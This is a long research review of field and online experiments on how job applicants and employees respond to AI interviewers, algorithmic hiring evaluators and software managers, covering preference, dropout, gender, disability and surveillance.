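Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for jobs that paid the equivalent of about $280 to $435 a month. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to three groups: 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. Some people applied more than once, so there were fewer applicants than applications.

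An applicant in the AI group spoke by phone to an agent called Anna AI. It immediately said it was an AI and told her that a human recruiter would evaluate the interview and make the decision. It then followed the same guide as the human recruiters, asking about her schedule, career goals and work experience, and adapted its follow-up questions to her answers. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Afterwards she took a half-hour test of her English and analytical skills.

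A recruiter then reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores, and decided whether to offer her a job. Recruiters made this decision in all three groups, so the experiment shows how applicants respond to an AI that interviews them, but not how they would respond to one that could reject them.

### More offers and more people still in the job

| Outcome, as a share of all applications in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
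|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applications, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still there a month later. These figures count everyone the researchers assigned to each group, including people who hung up on the AI, so they already account for refusals. Only 15% of the company's recruiters who were surveyed had expected AI interviews to lead to more offers, and 36% had expected fewer. The 2026 version adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

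Part of the reason may be that the AI covered more topics, an average of 6.8 per interview compared with 5.5 for human recruiters. Recruiters may also have judged the AI's interviews more generously than their own, since they knew which were which. But if they had simply lowered their standards, the extra hires should have been worse, and there is no sign of that. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60.1% of the AI group were still employed after a month, compared with 56.5% of the human group.

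PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as the company's Chief AI Economist in August 2025, after the study was complete.

### How applicants took it

Applicants who received an offer accepted it about as often after an AI interview (92.1%) as after a human one (93.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). In a survey, both groups were about equally likely to recommend the company to a friend (8.97 out of 10 for the AI group and 8.84 for the human group) and rated the fairness of the interview similarly. The AI group found the conversation less natural but was less likely to report gender discrimination (3.3% compared with 6.0%).

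Only 14% of invited applicants completed the survey, and those who had refused to talk to the AI may have been less likely to reply, so the interview transcripts are a better source on refusals. In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant said she was unwilling to continue with an AI, and another 7% ended because the system failed.

Some applicants may have avoided the AI without saying so. Applicants were unavailable in 14% of AI interviews and unresponsive or distracted in another 12%, compared with 9% and 7% of human interviews. However, human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, while only 7% of AI interviews ended that way. Some applicants whom a recruiter would have cut off may instead have lost interest during a longer AI interview. The true rate of avoidance was probably somewhat above 5%, but it's hard to say by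 how much.

### Choosing the interviewer

Overall, 78% of applicants chose the AI. The share was 69% among those who applied in person at a recruitment site and 82% among those who applied online.

Online applicants could choose a human or AI interviewer when they received the interview invitation. If they didn't reply in time, the AI agent phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which they wanted. The company added this call because most applicants had never spoken to such a system and might be apprehensive. But someone already on the phone with the AI may have found it easiest to carry on. In-person applicants didn't get this call, so their figure is probably a better guide to what applicants wanted, although the recruiters who offered them the choice could have steered them.

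Convenience probably explains part of the gap between the two routes. The AI could interview online applicants at any hour, including immediately after the invitation. Among online applicants who eventually started work, the median wait between applying and the interview was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 with a human. Applicants already at a recruitment site had less to gain from this flexibility. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, the researchers suggest that applicants may also prefer the AI because they see it as more objective and its interviews as more standardised.

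The faster AI interview didn't get applicants hired sooner. Recruiters took longer to review interviews they hadn't conducted, and the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days in the AI group, compared with 2.6 in the human group. Applicants choosing between an AI and a human interviewer had no obvious way to know about this delay.

Attitudes to AI made surprisingly little difference to which interviewer applicants chose. Of the survey respondents who expected AI to affect them positively at work, 77% had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to affect them negatively. It would therefore be wrong to predict from the second group's worry about AI at work that they would choose a human interviewer.

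### What the choice tells an employer

Applicants who chose the human interviewer scored slightly higher on the standardised test than those who chose the AI. They averaged 3.37 out of 6 for English, compared with 3.14, and 49.8 out of 100 for analytical skills, compared with 47.5. An applicant's choice of interviewer therefore gives some information about her skills.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of 100 applicants are strong, and that 70% of the strong ones and 86% of the weak ones choose the AI. Then 35 of the 78 applicants who choose the AI are strong (45%), compared with 15 of the 22 who choose the human (68%). An employer who knew this pattern would have reason to prefer an applicant who chose the human over one who chose the AI, even if the two interviewed equally well.

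In a follow-up paper, *Choice as Signal*, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the Philippine data to build a model of who gains and loses when applicants can choose. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises the results for three scenarios.

| Scenario | Employer | Stronger applicants | Weaker applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer ignores the choice | Loses | Gain | Gain |
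| Employer uses the choice, and applicants don't know | Gains | Gain | Lose |
| Employer uses the choice, and applicants know | Gains slightly | Gain slightly | Lose |

In the first scenario, applicants pick the interviewer they expect to make them look better. The employer doesn't correct for this, so it hires more people, including more poor matches. In the other two, the employer treats the choice as evidence of ability, and weaker applicants end up worse off than if it had assigned interviewers at random. This happens even if they know how the employer interprets the choice, because choosing the human interviewer to look stronger would mean giving up the interview in which they expected to do better.

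These results come from a model, so they don't show that PSG's recruiters penalised anyone for choosing the AI. The recruiters knew whether an in-person applicant had chosen her interviewer or the researchers had assigned one. They didn't know this for online applicants, so they couldn't have penalised those applicants for their choice.

The same problem could affect an opt-out, because a right to a human assessment is worth less if the employer can hold its use against the applicant. Recruiters in the experiment couldn't tell which applicants had chosen their interviewer, but only because the researchers had assigned interviewers to most applicants. If every applicant could choose, anyone who opened a transcript would know whether that applicant had picked a human or an AI. In Jabarian and Reshidi's simulations, combining human and AI screening produced the best results overall.

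### Recorded interviews for technology jobs

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested recorded interviews among 3,296 applicants for real US jobs in programming, web design and content creation. Every applicant received an email saying they had passed the first stage, but the next step varied at random.

One group only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested. A second group had to schedule a live interview with a person on Zoom. The rest had to record their answers on video or audio, and the email told them whether an AI or the hiring team would assess the recording. The live interviewer asked the same questions used in the recorded interviews and could not depart from them.

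| Next step | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 85% |
| Live online interview with a person | 68% |
| Audio recording, human assessor | about 44% |
| Audio recording, AI assessor | about 42% |
| Video recording, human assessor | about 39% |
| Video recording, AI assessor | about 36% |

Most of the drop in completed interviews came from the recorded format. Overall, 40% of applicants completed a recorded interview, 28 percentage points fewer than completed a live one, even though a recording needed no appointment and gave them more time to prepare. The live group had only 94 people, but the gap is still large after allowing for a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

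Whether an AI or a human would assess them mattered much less. Applicants were about 3 points less likely to finish if the assessor was an AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 1. Asking for video instead of audio had a clearer effect, lowering completion by 6 points. If Avery and colleagues had compared only a live human interview with an AI-assessed video, they would have found a gap of roughly 30 points, and it would have been easy to wrongly attribute most of it to the AI.

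To find out why people dropped out, Avery and colleagues ran a vignette experiment with 606 people who said they would apply for the advertised jobs. Participants thought an employer would invite more candidates to a recorded interview than to a live one, and they considered the recorded process less fair. The first belief makes dropping out fairly sensible, because an employer can send a recording link to everyone, while a recruiter who sets aside half an hour for an applicant must think that person has some chance.

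### What the employer gains and loses

The recorded interviews also put off well-qualified people, so an employer could lose more than the weak or half-hearted applicants. Among applicants with a college degree, 87% confirmed their interest when they only had to click, 67% completed a live interview and 41% completed a recorded one. Avery and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured applicant quality by experience, by CV score or by later employment.

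Women and men were equally likely to click the link, but women were 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview. But when an AI tool and professional recruiters scored the same completed interviews, the AI gave women and underrepresented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did. In shortlists based on the AI's scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of those minorities over 7 points higher. An employer that adopts both recorded interviews and AI scoring could therefore lose women at the interview stage and then shortlist more of those who remain.

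The AI's scores, based only on transcripts, were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found a new job a year later and how senior it was. But these outcomes don't measure how well applicants did their new jobs. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so some applicants may have been hired partly because the same software scored them highly again. That would make the tool look better at spotting talent than it is.

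### Telling job seekers that AI is involved

AI can also deter job seekers before anyone has assessed them. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers. One group was told that AI would match them with employers, another that humans would, and a third was told nothing about who would do the matching. Participation was about a quarter lower in the AI group than in either of the others.

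People who were told nothing behaved like those who had been promised a human, so only disclosing the AI had an effect. Perhaps the people who were told nothing assumed that a person would do the matching. An employer that says nothing about its software may therefore attract applicants who would have stayed away if they had known, which makes a large number of applications even weaker evidence that applicants accept AI.

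The reasons resemble those in the recorded-interview study. Job seekers' responses depended on how they expected AI to affect the quality of the match, the information used and the number of competitors. The pattern was strongest among people with a background in science or technology, who probably knew more about AI. If job seekers stay away because they expect more competition, becoming more familiar with these systems may not make them less reluctant.

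### "I withdrew because of an AI interview"

In a survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, 38% of US candidates said they had withdrawn because of an AI interview, and another 12% said they would (Burleigh, 2026, *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round*, Fortune). About 51% of those who had completed an AI interview had never heard back or were still waiting, though Burleigh points out that there were no figures for human interviewers to compare this with.

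The 38% should also be compared with how many applicants drop out when a person conducts the interview. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, 32% of applicants invited to a live interview with a person didn't complete it, and 15% didn't click a link to say they were still interested. People often drop out of hiring processes because they find another job, miss an email or change their minds. Some of those who remember leaving because of the AI might have left anyway.

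The survey also asked about a candidate's whole history, whereas an experiment measures one application. In the Philippines, applicants ended 5% of AI interviews by refusing to continue. Someone who walked away at that rate would have a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten interviews. The Greenhouse figure could therefore be accurate even if most applicants accept most AI interviews.

Greenhouse's chief people officer, Sharawn Tipton, told Fortune that candidates are "walking from bad experiences caused by bad AI", not from AI itself. Greenhouse sells hiring software and so has an interest in this explanation, but the experiments give it some support, since applicants reacted very differently to a conversation than to a recording. Tipton also advises employers to show candidates that a person reviews the AI's assessment and to offer them a human interviewer.

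*Better Together* reports that of 4,323 people who applied for four engineering jobs on LinkedIn, only 1,108 completed the AI interview. The dropout rate alone can't show how many applicants were avoiding AI, because nobody in the experiment had a human interview at the same stage. Applying on LinkedIn can take very little effort, so many of those who dropped out might have skipped a human interview too.

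### Why words and behaviour differ

Financial need may have led applicants in the Philippines to sit through an interview they disliked, because the jobs paid well compared with other work open to people with similar skills. But need can't explain why most applicants who were given a choice picked the AI, since they could have chosen a human interviewer and kept their chance of the same job. It also doesn't explain why so many American applicants gave up a chance of a job rather than record their answers, unless they had better alternatives.

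Convenience better explains the choice, and poll questions usually leave it out. Respondents who say they prefer a human aren't choosing between an AI interview tonight and a human one tomorrow. But recorded interviews are also convenient, and applicants avoided them. Applicants may have been more willing to talk to the voice agent because it responded to what they said, or because a live call felt like a real step towards a job. It's hard to be sure, because the two experiments also differed in country and type of work. Jabarian cautions that today's voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

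Much of the apparent contradiction disappears when we consider who makes the hiring decision. Poll respondents most strongly oppose AI that makes the final decision, and the job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues cared a great deal about who decides. Anna AI told applicants that a recruiter would decide, so they could consistently prefer an interview with software and oppose automated rejections.

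It is less clear whether that promise won applicants over. In the technology-jobs experiment, saying that an AI would assess the interview made little difference, although applicants may have assumed that a person would still make the final decision. They also had no human alternative, so the 3-point effect measures only how many people would give up an application to avoid AI assessment. Many more may have disliked it. Including a human in the process does not always reassure people either. In an online experiment, *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026), participants were less likely to apply when a language model took part in the evaluation, even alongside a human. No field experiment has yet let real applicants choose who makes the final decision.

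The people in these studies may also differ from those in the polls. Most of the Philippine applicants were between 20 and 30, and among those who answered the survey, 47% expected AI to affect them positively at work and 19% negatively. Everyone in the experiment had already applied, so it couldn't count people who had stayed away, and the disclosure experiment suggests there can be many of them. An employer that advertises its use of AI could find its applicants quite happy with the AI interview, partly because the people who object to it never applied.

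## Which applicants prefer an algorithm to a human, and why?

Applicants are more likely to choose an algorithm when they think they have performed well, or when they expect the human to be biased against people like them. In Jabarian and Henkel's field experiment, most applicants who could choose picked an AI interviewer, but a recruiter made the decision either way. Several online experiments have let participants choose whether a human or an algorithm makes the decision, and paid them if the result was favourable. The payments were tiny compared with a salary, but they gave participants a reason to think about which evaluator would favour them.

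### Strong and weak candidates

Fumagalli, Rezaei and Salomons (2022), in *OK Computer*, studied workers on an online platform. According to the plan Fumagalli registered in 2020, the workers searched a three-by-three grid for two numbers that added up to 100. They did this ten times, and faster workers counted as better candidates. Each worker then chose a human or an algorithmic recruiter. Both recruiters received the same part of the worker's results, along with her age, gender, education and ethnicity.

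The researchers measured willingness to pay by having a computer assign each worker a recruiter, then letting the worker pay to switch to a different one. They also told a randomly chosen group of workers how their performance compared with the median.

The algorithm was a regression trained on data from 345 earlier workers. Workers who chose the human were also evaluated by a formula. Students at Utrecht University had rated earlier candidates, and the researchers calculated how much weight each student gave to speed and to personal details. They then applied one student's weights to each worker who chose the human, so these workers could not win over the recruiter or explain a bad result.

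Workers thought that human recruiters made more mistakes and gave more weight to personal characteristics, while the algorithm gave more weight to performance. Workers who had outperformed others preferred the algorithm, and those who had done worse preferred the human. Fumagalli and colleagues also found some evidence, which they call only suggestive, that beliefs about gender bias influenced the choice.

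In the RAND experiment, by contrast, people doubted the algorithm's accuracy more, perhaps because judging a job application is much harder for software than timing a number search.

A weak candidate can have good reason to prefer a human evaluator who is less accurate than an algorithm. In an experiment reported in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022), an algorithm picked the better of two workers 67% of the time, and human managers did so 56% of the time. The weaker worker therefore had a 33% chance of being picked by the algorithm and a 44% chance with a manager. Someone who avoids the algorithm for this reason may know that it is more accurate.

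### An algorithm that ignores gender

Dargnies and colleagues had 744 Americans solve visual puzzles, count zeros in a grid, and then do a "job task" that mixed the two. Each worker chose whether an algorithm or another participant, acting as manager, would make the hiring decision. Whichever it was would choose between two workers based on their gender and their results in the first two tasks. Workers earned an extra 50 pence if hired.

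| What workers knew about the algorithm | Share who chose it over a manager |
|---|---|
| It uses gender | 46.7% |
| It uses gender, and workers see the formula | 50.6% |
| It ignores gender | 59.1% |

Removing gender from the algorithm's inputs raised the share of people who chose it by about 12 points. The manager still knew each worker's gender, so anyone worried about bias had a clear reason to avoid the human in this version.

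Men and women responded similarly to the change, although it removed an advantage for women. The algorithm that used gender favoured women because they did better in the job task than men with the same earlier results. Managers also favoured women slightly, though less strongly than the algorithm did. Workers expected both to favour men, guessing on average that managers would hire 56 men for every 44 women and that the algorithm would hire 52 for every 48.

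The formula shown to some workers deducted 0.35 points from men, about as much as they would lose by solving one puzzle fewer. Even so, disclosure didn't put men off significantly more than women, and its overall effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). But with about 250 workers in each version, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 13, so the experiment is too small to show that explaining an algorithm makes no difference. Dargnies and colleagues also note that some workers may have found the formula hard to follow, or so simple that they doubted it.

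Workers' confidence in their own performance was more clearly related to their choice. Someone who thought she had outperformed 70 out of 100 workers was about 9 points more likely to choose the algorithm than someone who thought she had outperformed 40. This fits *OK Computer*, although Dargnies and colleagues didn't vary confidence at random. Women rated their own performance lower than men rated theirs, which might make some women more reluctant to choose an algorithm even if they trusted it as much as men did.

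Confidence had the opposite association among managers, so a confident manager may refuse to use an algorithm that a confident applicant wants. Managers who overestimated how often they picked the better worker were less likely to hand the decision to the algorithm. Without feedback, 34% of managers delegated, but this rose to 50% when they learned how many good choices they had made before deciding whether to delegate.

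Workers also seem to have chosen the evaluator they expected to favour them, and those expectations were often wrong. Women chose the algorithm more often if they thought it treated women more favourably than managers did, and men did the same if they thought it treated men more favourably. But only 50.5% of workers chose the evaluator that was more likely to hire them, about the same as if they had chosen at random.

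### When the human is a man or a woman

Whether applicants prefer an algorithm to a human can depend on the human's gender. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, recruited unemployed American job seekers and offered each a $0.50 bonus if her job prospects were rated better than another unemployed person's. Participants chose either an algorithm or a human research assistant to assess them, and the researchers randomly varied whether the assistant was a man or a woman.

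In a second study, participants imagined applying for their dream job and made a similar choice with no money at stake. The table shows how many chose the algorithm.

| Participants | Human alternative is a man | Human alternative is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| 76 unemployed women, for a bonus | 66% | 39% |
| 42 unemployed men, for a bonus | 60% | 71% |
| 164 women, imagined job | 46% | 25% |
| 226 men, imagined job | 26% | 36% |

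Most of the unemployed women wanted the algorithm over a man, but only a minority wanted it over a woman. If the researchers had offered them "a human" without specifying gender, about half might have chosen the algorithm, and it would have been easy to conclude that women have no particular preference.

Men also tended to avoid the other sex, but neither difference was statistically significant. The bonus study had only 42 men, so it could have missed even a large effect. The women's result is also imprecise, because a 27-point difference between two groups of about 38 people is compatible with a true difference of 5 to nearly 50 points.

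The second study supports the first, but Pethig and Kroenung initially found no significant difference among the women who passed both comprehension checks (44% compared with 31%). They then recruited 200 more participants, and the result in the table includes them. Adding participants after seeing a nonsignificant result makes a false positive more likely, though the difference was also large when they included everyone who had failed the second check.

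In a third study, 599 people answered questions about an internal application for a new role. The results suggested that women prefer an algorithm to a man partly because they expect the algorithm to be more objective. Women can believe this and still know that algorithms are sometimes biased, as long as they think the man would be more biased.

### Suspecting discrimination after a rejection

Replacing a manager with an algorithm may also make rejected people less likely to suspect discrimination. In *Reducing perceptions of discrimination*, Ruebeck (2025) varied how online workers were selected for a harder, better-paid proofreading task. Those who were not selected then explained in their own words how their profile would have had to differ for them to get it.

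Among women and men from racial minorities, about 40% cited demographics when a manager who knew their race and gender made the decision, compared with about 20% when an algorithm did. White men did not perceive discrimination. Ruebeck reported these figures in a 2023 plan for a follow-up experiment, using the first experiment's results to work out how many people to recruit.

A fifth of these workers suspected the algorithm of discrimination even though it didn't use race or gender. They may have misunderstood how it worked, or they may have realised that education and test scores can disadvantage some groups even when the software has no data on race. Ruebeck designed the follow-up to find out which. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi, 2026) reports that members of legally protected groups react more negatively to algorithmic discrimination when it comes from unrepresentative training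 data or from details that stand in for a protected characteristic.

An employer might get much of the same benefit by hiding applicants' demographics from its managers. For the follow-up, Ruebeck also used a rate of about 20% for a manager who couldn't see race or gender, when workers knew the people chosen earlier were mostly white men. If that is right, what the decision-maker knows matters at least as much as whether it is human.

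### Whether to apply at all

In real hiring, applicants who distrust every evaluator on offer can choose not to apply, but the experiments described so far didn't give them that option. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* measured this decision among 1,191 people in the United Kingdom. Participants did mental arithmetic, then wrote a short application about their motivation, strategy and how well they thought they had done. They could take a guaranteed £4 or apply for a job that paid £16 to the person with the highest-scoring application in a group of four and nothing to the others. Anyone with more than a 25% chance of coming first would therefore earn more on average by applying.

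Each participant made this decision under four arrangements: a human scored the applications alone, GPT-4o scored them alone, a human set the final scores after seeing GPT-4o's, or GPT-4o set the final scores after it was given the human's. GPT-4o, a 2024 model used in ChatGPT, is far weaker than current systems. In the table, "non-competitive" participants are those who had turned down winner-takes-all pay in the arithmetic task.

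| Who sets the final score | Women who applied | Men who applied | Non-competitive women | Non-competitive men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 33.4% | 33.1% | 23.4% | 20.3% |
| Human, after seeing the AI's score | 31.0% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 20.1% |
| AI, after seeing the human's score | 29.8% | 31.0% | 19.2% | 16.6% |
| AI alone | 28.8% | 30.0% | 19.2% | 15.8% |

No arrangement with AI attracted more men or women overall than human evaluation alone. Evaluation by AI alone deterred both, reducing applications by about an eighth. When a human made the final decision with AI advice, the overall fall was small and not statistically significant. These reactions were much weaker than in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where a human decision raised the chance of choosing a system by more than a quarter. Those job seekers compared hiring systems directly, whereas people here had to give up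 a chance of £16 to avoid the AI.

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* reports that AI evaluation lowered women's applications more than men's, by 4.6 points compared with 3.2, but the evidence for a difference is weak. Based on the published standard errors, the 1.4-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the effect could easily be the same for both.

Competitive men applied at about the same rate under every arrangement. The paper attributes the drop in applications mainly to non-competitive people, which fits the results for men better than those for women. Applications from competitive women fell from 55.4% to 50.0% under pure AI evaluation, a slightly larger drop than among non-competitive women. The drop among competitive women wasn't statistically significant, but the sample included only 184 of them.

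Some of the people who stayed away would have done well. Non-competitive women expected a score of 5.9 out of 10 from the AI and received 6.2 on average. This was the highest score of any group, although their lead over the men was only marginally significant. Competitive men expected 6.8 and received 4.7.

All four groups expected lower scores from the AI than from a human. This needn't have discouraged anyone from applying, because scoring everyone harshly doesn't change who ranks first. The aversion to AI also remained when the researchers controlled for expected scores and attitudes such as trust in AI. Participants reported these beliefs only after deciding whether to apply, so they may have adjusted them to fit their decisions.

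### Conflicting findings on gender and race

Other research suggests that AI can attract women. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, found that AI assessment could more than double the share of women among top applicants for technology jobs, according to the literature review in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*. Those women thought AI would be less prejudiced than a person. But in the recorded-interview experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues, also in technology, women were less likely than men to complete the interview.

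The findings may conflict partly because participants had different human evaluators in mind. A woman applying for a technology job may picture a male recruiter who doubts her ability, while the British participants knew only that the evaluator was another person online. The same literature review cites a 2023 study by Schulte Steinberg and Hohenberger in which people generally preferred a female evaluator to AI, much as the women in Pethig and Kroenung's study did. But nobody has run the British experiment with evaluators of known gender, so this explanation is plausible but untested. It also doesn't explain the results for recorded interviews, where the format itself put many people off.

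Findings on the effect of hiding gender also conflict. In the British experiment, hiding candidates' gender from evaluators did not significantly affect applications. But a gender-blind algorithm was clearly more popular in the experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, and Northeastern University's *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair* reports a similar preference for algorithms that are blind to race or gender. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding gender and age from recruiters in a simulated job market for coding work encouraged applications from people who didn't fit the stereotype.

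Dargnies and colleagues hid gender only from the algorithm, which made the algorithm look better than the manager. The British researchers hid it from both the human and the AI, so neither gained an advantage. Hiding gender from both can't explain why the British result differs from Boring and colleagues', but the British experiment could have missed a real effect. Its confidence intervals include disclosure lowering men's applications by up to 12 points or raising women's by up to 9, either of which would be larger than the effect of AI evaluation.

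There is much less evidence on race. Pethig and Kroenung's bonus study included only white participants, and the British experiment analysed gender but not race. Ruebeck's first experiment recruited extra Black, Asian and Hispanic workers, but each group made up only about 7% of the sample for each sex. The follow-up couldn't compare racial groups because the available minority workers on the recruitment site had already taken part in the first experiment. US polls on race and AI hiring are also mixed, so it is too early to say that minority applicants in general prefer either kind of evaluator.

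### Blind and low-vision job seekers

Some applicants want a human because they need someone to make sense of an unusual application. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2024 interviews with 17 people, ten of whom were unemployed. Several believed that software had rejected them before they could explain how they would do the job. One said the problem was that "an algorithm filtered you out before you could even get to a human", not that a recruiter had turned them down.

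These job seekers expected a person to be more flexible. One thought that a human might overlook bad formatting in a résumé, whereas AI would "only go by certain rules". Some worried that software judged the layout or images in an application, which they couldn't easily check themselves. Another feared being rejected automatically for answering that they didn't drive, when a person might have called them for an interview anyway.

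The last example doesn't require AI, since an eligibility question could have the same effect. If driving isn't essential to the job, a reviewer who sees the whole application can ask how the applicant would get to work or meet clients, but one who sees only a failed requirement will probably confirm the rejection.

Some participants tried to get past the software by copying keywords from job advertisements into their applications or asking ChatGPT which words a screening system would look for. One refused to use AI in their job search because they didn't want employers to use it on them. Others relied on friends and personal contacts, who could sometimes help them reach an employer without automated screening.

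The interviews don't show how often software wrongly rejects blind applicants. Participants usually couldn't see how an employer had decided, and Imteyaz and colleagues didn't interview sighted job seekers for comparison. Human recruiters can also be prejudiced against disabled people, so a blind applicant who has experienced this might reasonably prefer an algorithm. The participants in this study, though, mostly seemed to expect a human to at least listen.

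A right to human review helps only applicants who can request it. Imteyaz and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 28% of blind and low-vision job seekers could complete job applications on their own. An employer that puts its appeal form on the same inaccessible website as its application would exclude many of the people who most need human review.

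## When do employees accept software as their manager?

Employees can accept a software manager without much objection, even one that pays them less than a human would. They object much more to close surveillance, and adding a human supervisor seems to do little to reduce that objection. Employees can spend every shift under an automated system, while an applicant may deal with one only once, so employees have reason to care about how closely it monitors them and whether they have any say in how it works, as well as who makes the final decision.

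### An AI manager in Minecraft

Most experiments on algorithmic management ask people to imagine a workplace. For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues built one in Minecraft, a video game in which players mine materials and make tools. The 382 workers already played the game, so they had some idea of their own skill. Each tried to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds while a manager's avatar watched. After each round, the manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, for a bonus of nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents respectively.

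The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four managers. The first was another player who had done well in training. The second was an AI that applied rules about how quickly a worker should progress towards the pickaxe. The third was a human who saw this AI's recommendation before giving each rating. The fourth was a different AI, trained on ratings that online workers had given to videos of the game.

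| Manager | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average bonus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on video ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, but its workers rated their evaluations as equally fair on average and did not report significantly less motivation. The other AI paid about 60% less, and its workers rated their evaluations as less fair and reported less motivation.

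Dong and colleagues think workers react less emotionally to a low rating from software. Before the first round, the workers had rated their own skill on the same three levels. Under a human manager, workers who were rated lower than they had rated themselves thought the evaluation was much less fair than the others did. The published coefficients imply that this difference was less than half as large under the rule-based AI. A low rating from a person can feel disrespectful, but people may assume that a program intends no disrespect.

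Workers whose human managers received the AI's advice again minded being rated below their own estimate. But these workers knew only that their manager was a human player, so the experiment doesn't show how employees would respond to a manager who openly relies on software, which is the more common arrangement at work.

### What the workers could notice

The workers were probably less docile than the 40% figure suggests, because it refers only to the bonus, and everyone also received $7.80 for taking part. Over three rounds, the average bonus came to about 87 cents under a human and 54 cents under the rule-based AI, so total pay was only about 4% lower with the AI.

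Workers also had no way of knowing that a human would have paid them more, so they had not agreed to give up the higher pay. The rule-based AI left fewer people with nothing than the human managers did, and it saved money by almost never giving the top rating. Since 61% of workers had called themselves intermediate, many got about what they expected.

The contrast between the two AI managers is also uncertain. The estimated effect on motivation was −0.07 under the rule-based AI and −0.14 under the other, each with a margin of error of about 0.13. Only the second effect is statistically significant, but the difference between them could easily be chance. Some loss of motivation under the rule-based AI is therefore quite possible. Motivation was measured by workers' own reports of their enjoyment, effort, sense of pressure and freedom of choice, so we can't tell from it whether they worked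 any less hard.

Some evidence from real work suggests that employees don't always resent instructions from software. UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment by Bing Bai and colleagues in a retail distribution warehouse, where some workers believed that an algorithm had set their workload and others believed that a manager had. The first group was 17.9% more productive on average, before the researchers adjusted for differences in the workers and their workloads. Higher output doesn't show that they liked the arrangement, and Dong and colleagues cite other experiments in which algorithmic management or surveillance lowered motivation or increased resistance.

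Dong and colleagues argue, partly from their own earlier work, that imagined AI can be more off-putting than real AI. If so, vignettes may exaggerate how badly employees would react to a software manager. The Minecraft study may understate the reaction, because forty minutes is too short for resentment to build up as it could over months of low ratings. The sample was also young and 70% male.

Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation" and do not recommend AI managers based on these results, which they say "are not good news". Employers who underpay people usually risk complaints, slacking or resignations. If software dampens those reactions, one of the usual limits on bad treatment disappears. The researchers therefore want auditors to check whether a system suppresses workers' objections, as well as whether it is efficient and accurate. Chao and Choi similarly found that people are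 less inclined to appeal a negative decision when AI makes it.

The workers in the experiment also couldn't talk to one another. In a real workplace, some of them would probably have compared ratings and discovered that the AI rated almost nobody "advanced". Their calm acceptance is therefore weak evidence of what they would accept if they knew this.

### A person beside the safety monitor

Adding human supervisors to AI monitoring did not detectably improve how people rated a job in an experiment by Nikolova (2026), *Let Me Check on You*. The 2,172 participants, all adults in the Netherlands, rated the job of a 40-year-old assembly-line worker in a large factory before and after reading that the company was introducing a monitoring system. The system would continuously check for hazards such as faulty machines, missing protective equipment and tired workers, and would give immediate advice,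 such as to take a break. Participants were randomly assigned to read that trained human supervisors, an AI, or both together would do the monitoring.

The table shows how the two systems with AI compared with human supervisors alone, in standard deviations.

| Rating | AI only | AI and human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's satisfaction with the job | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness of the job | −0.11 | −0.11 |
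| Social usefulness of the job | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Respect for workers' dignity | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Respect for workers' privacy | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| Effectiveness | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |

The effects on job quality are small. A drop of 0.15 standard deviations in satisfaction is roughly a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale. The effects on dignity and privacy are about three to four times as large, although analysing those ratings was not part of Nikolova's main plan. Respondents thought the AI would prevent accidents about as well as people would, so doubts about its competence can't explain much of their dislike.

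Nikolova had expected the mixed system to fall somewhere between the other two, because workers would still have a supervisor who could talk to them and take responsibility. The result seems at odds with Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which job seekers cared a great deal about having a human decide. But the Dutch respondents were judging a monitoring system, and under the mixed version both the AI and a human supervisor watch the worker. Human involvement may ease worries about who decides but do little to ease worries about privacy.

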